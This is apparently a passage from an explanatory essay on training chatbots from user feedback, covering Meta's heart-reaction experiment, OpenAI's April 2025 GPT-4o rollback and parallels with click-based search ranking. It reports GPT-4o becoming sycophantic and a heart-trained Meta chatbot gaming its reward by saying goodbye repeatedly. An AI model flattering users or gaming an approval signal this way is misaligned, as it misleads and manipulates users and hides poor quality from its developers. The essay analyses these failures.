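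The feedback was too noisy to use on its own. Without filtering, the method gained only 2.5 percentage points, compared with more than 20 when a ready-made reward model removed poor revisions. Another problem is that users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, but Jin and colleagues used the complaints to revise answers by Llama. They kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to avoid training on ChatGPT's text.

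In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had mixed results with feedback from WildChat and another set of chat logs. Using the content of users' complaints helped on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer and more complex ones. Neither study tested its models on users of a live product.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a live test at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to come back in their second week. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

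The researchers trained a model to predict whether a message would get a heart, using a million messages, 10% of which had one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot on scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Three versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
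|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a gain of 28% means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to almost 19%. Its calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

The chatbot had learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart to close a conversation on a friendly note. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues say their approach maintains helpfulness and safety, but the 16% drop makes that hard to accept for the version that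 gained 28%.

Their model of hearts predicted live behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts each version received. This is not good evidence that hearts measure quality, however. The model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, uses feedback closer to that in the early search experiments. *AIGQ* (2026) describes its system, which suggests searches to shoppers and learns from how often they click on the suggestions. In a 30-day live test, the new system increased orders attributed to the suggestions by 10.3%. That figure covers the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of learning from clicks. In a separate ten-day test, updating the system daily from clicks raised the click-through rate.

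### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May 2025 it gave a more detailed explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part", and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that users' ratings can favour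 agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI therefore blamed the problem only partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other accounts were less careful, such as the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which reported that the company had attributed the problem to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically these ratings. OpenAI has not published a test that removes only the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed.

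Adding a signal can weaken the others. Meta kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 in all three versions, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54% when the researchers added hearts with a weight of 0.3.

Feedback from users also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. In these tests, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the favourable results. It later said this was the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when live tests look good.

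If a model is trained on users' approval, testing it on their approval can't show that approval is the wrong goal. Evaluating a search engine's rankings by clicks has the same weakness if users click on misleading titles.

### Which lessons from clicks apply to chat

Meta would probably have benefited from comparing replies within the same context. Its model for predicting hearts learned from messages in different conversations, so a goodbye could score well because people give hearts when they leave, even if the message was bad. Joachims's rankers compared only results for the same query, which removes differences in context. If Meta had compared two replies to the same message, it would have judged a premature goodbye against an answer.

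But comparing answers side by side doesn't remove a preference for flattery. Someone who likes agreeable answers can choose them as easily as she can give them a thumbs-up, and OpenAI's tests included side-by-side choices among their measures. Search results can also mislead people, but they don't usually praise the user.

Position bias matters less when an assistant gives only one answer, but the user then has nothing to skip. Click > Skip Above therefore can't be applied, since it relies on a page showing several options at once. Showing answers side by side lets users compare them again but may bring back the bias. A system can counter the bias by randomizing the order, as interleaving does and as Jin and colleagues did when people compared their models' answers.

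Missing feedback is a bigger problem in chat than in search. Students in the Cornell study clicked on at least one result for about 60% of queries, while Meta's users gave hearts to 0.1% of messages. Those hearts came disproportionately from certain uses, including personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot. The versions trained on hearts then gained the most hearts in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. People who ask for help with a spreadsheet have little reason to send a heart, so a system trained on hearts learns less about what they want.

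One possible remedy is to record behaviour that takes users no extra effort. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers from language models. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. The Cornell researchers had used eye tracking to interpret clicks, whereas this study used gaze itself as training data. Few users are likely to want an assistant to watch their eyes, and paid workers may read differently from people who need an answer.

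Another remedy is to compare groups instead of individuals. In *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed showing two random groups of users different versions of a reply and preferring the version with the better business result, such as more returning users. A reward model learns from these preferences with the formula Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Comparing groups averages out differences between people, but every pair of versions needs its own A/B test. If one message in a thousand gets a heart, reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take about 1.6 million messages in each group.

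Chat messages can also show what was wrong with an answer. A user who asks for more statistics has identified what the answer lacked, whereas a click on result 3 doesn't show what was wrong with result 2. The chat user has also read the whole answer, while a searcher usually clicks after reading only a title and a snippet.

### What these papers cite

Han and colleagues at Meta cited an inspiration for their method in recommendation systems, which have long learned from what users do. They cited work on recommendations at YouTube and Facebook, where models learn from clicks and views, but none of Joachims's papers and nothing on dueling bandits. Jin and colleagues traced their method to OpenAI's papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022 and to more recent work on chatbots. They discussed neither search clicks nor coactive learning as related work, although their revised answers serve much the same purpose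 as the improved versions in coactive learning.

Tucker and colleagues cited the 2009 papers on dueling bandits and described conventional RLHF as a form of dueling-bandit feedback in which the model supplies both answers. Joachims co-wrote both the 2009 papers and this one, so the description shows how he saw the relationship but is not evidence of how the inventors of RLHF saw it. Some later researchers have cited the paper, for example in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which is about language models that learn from their users.
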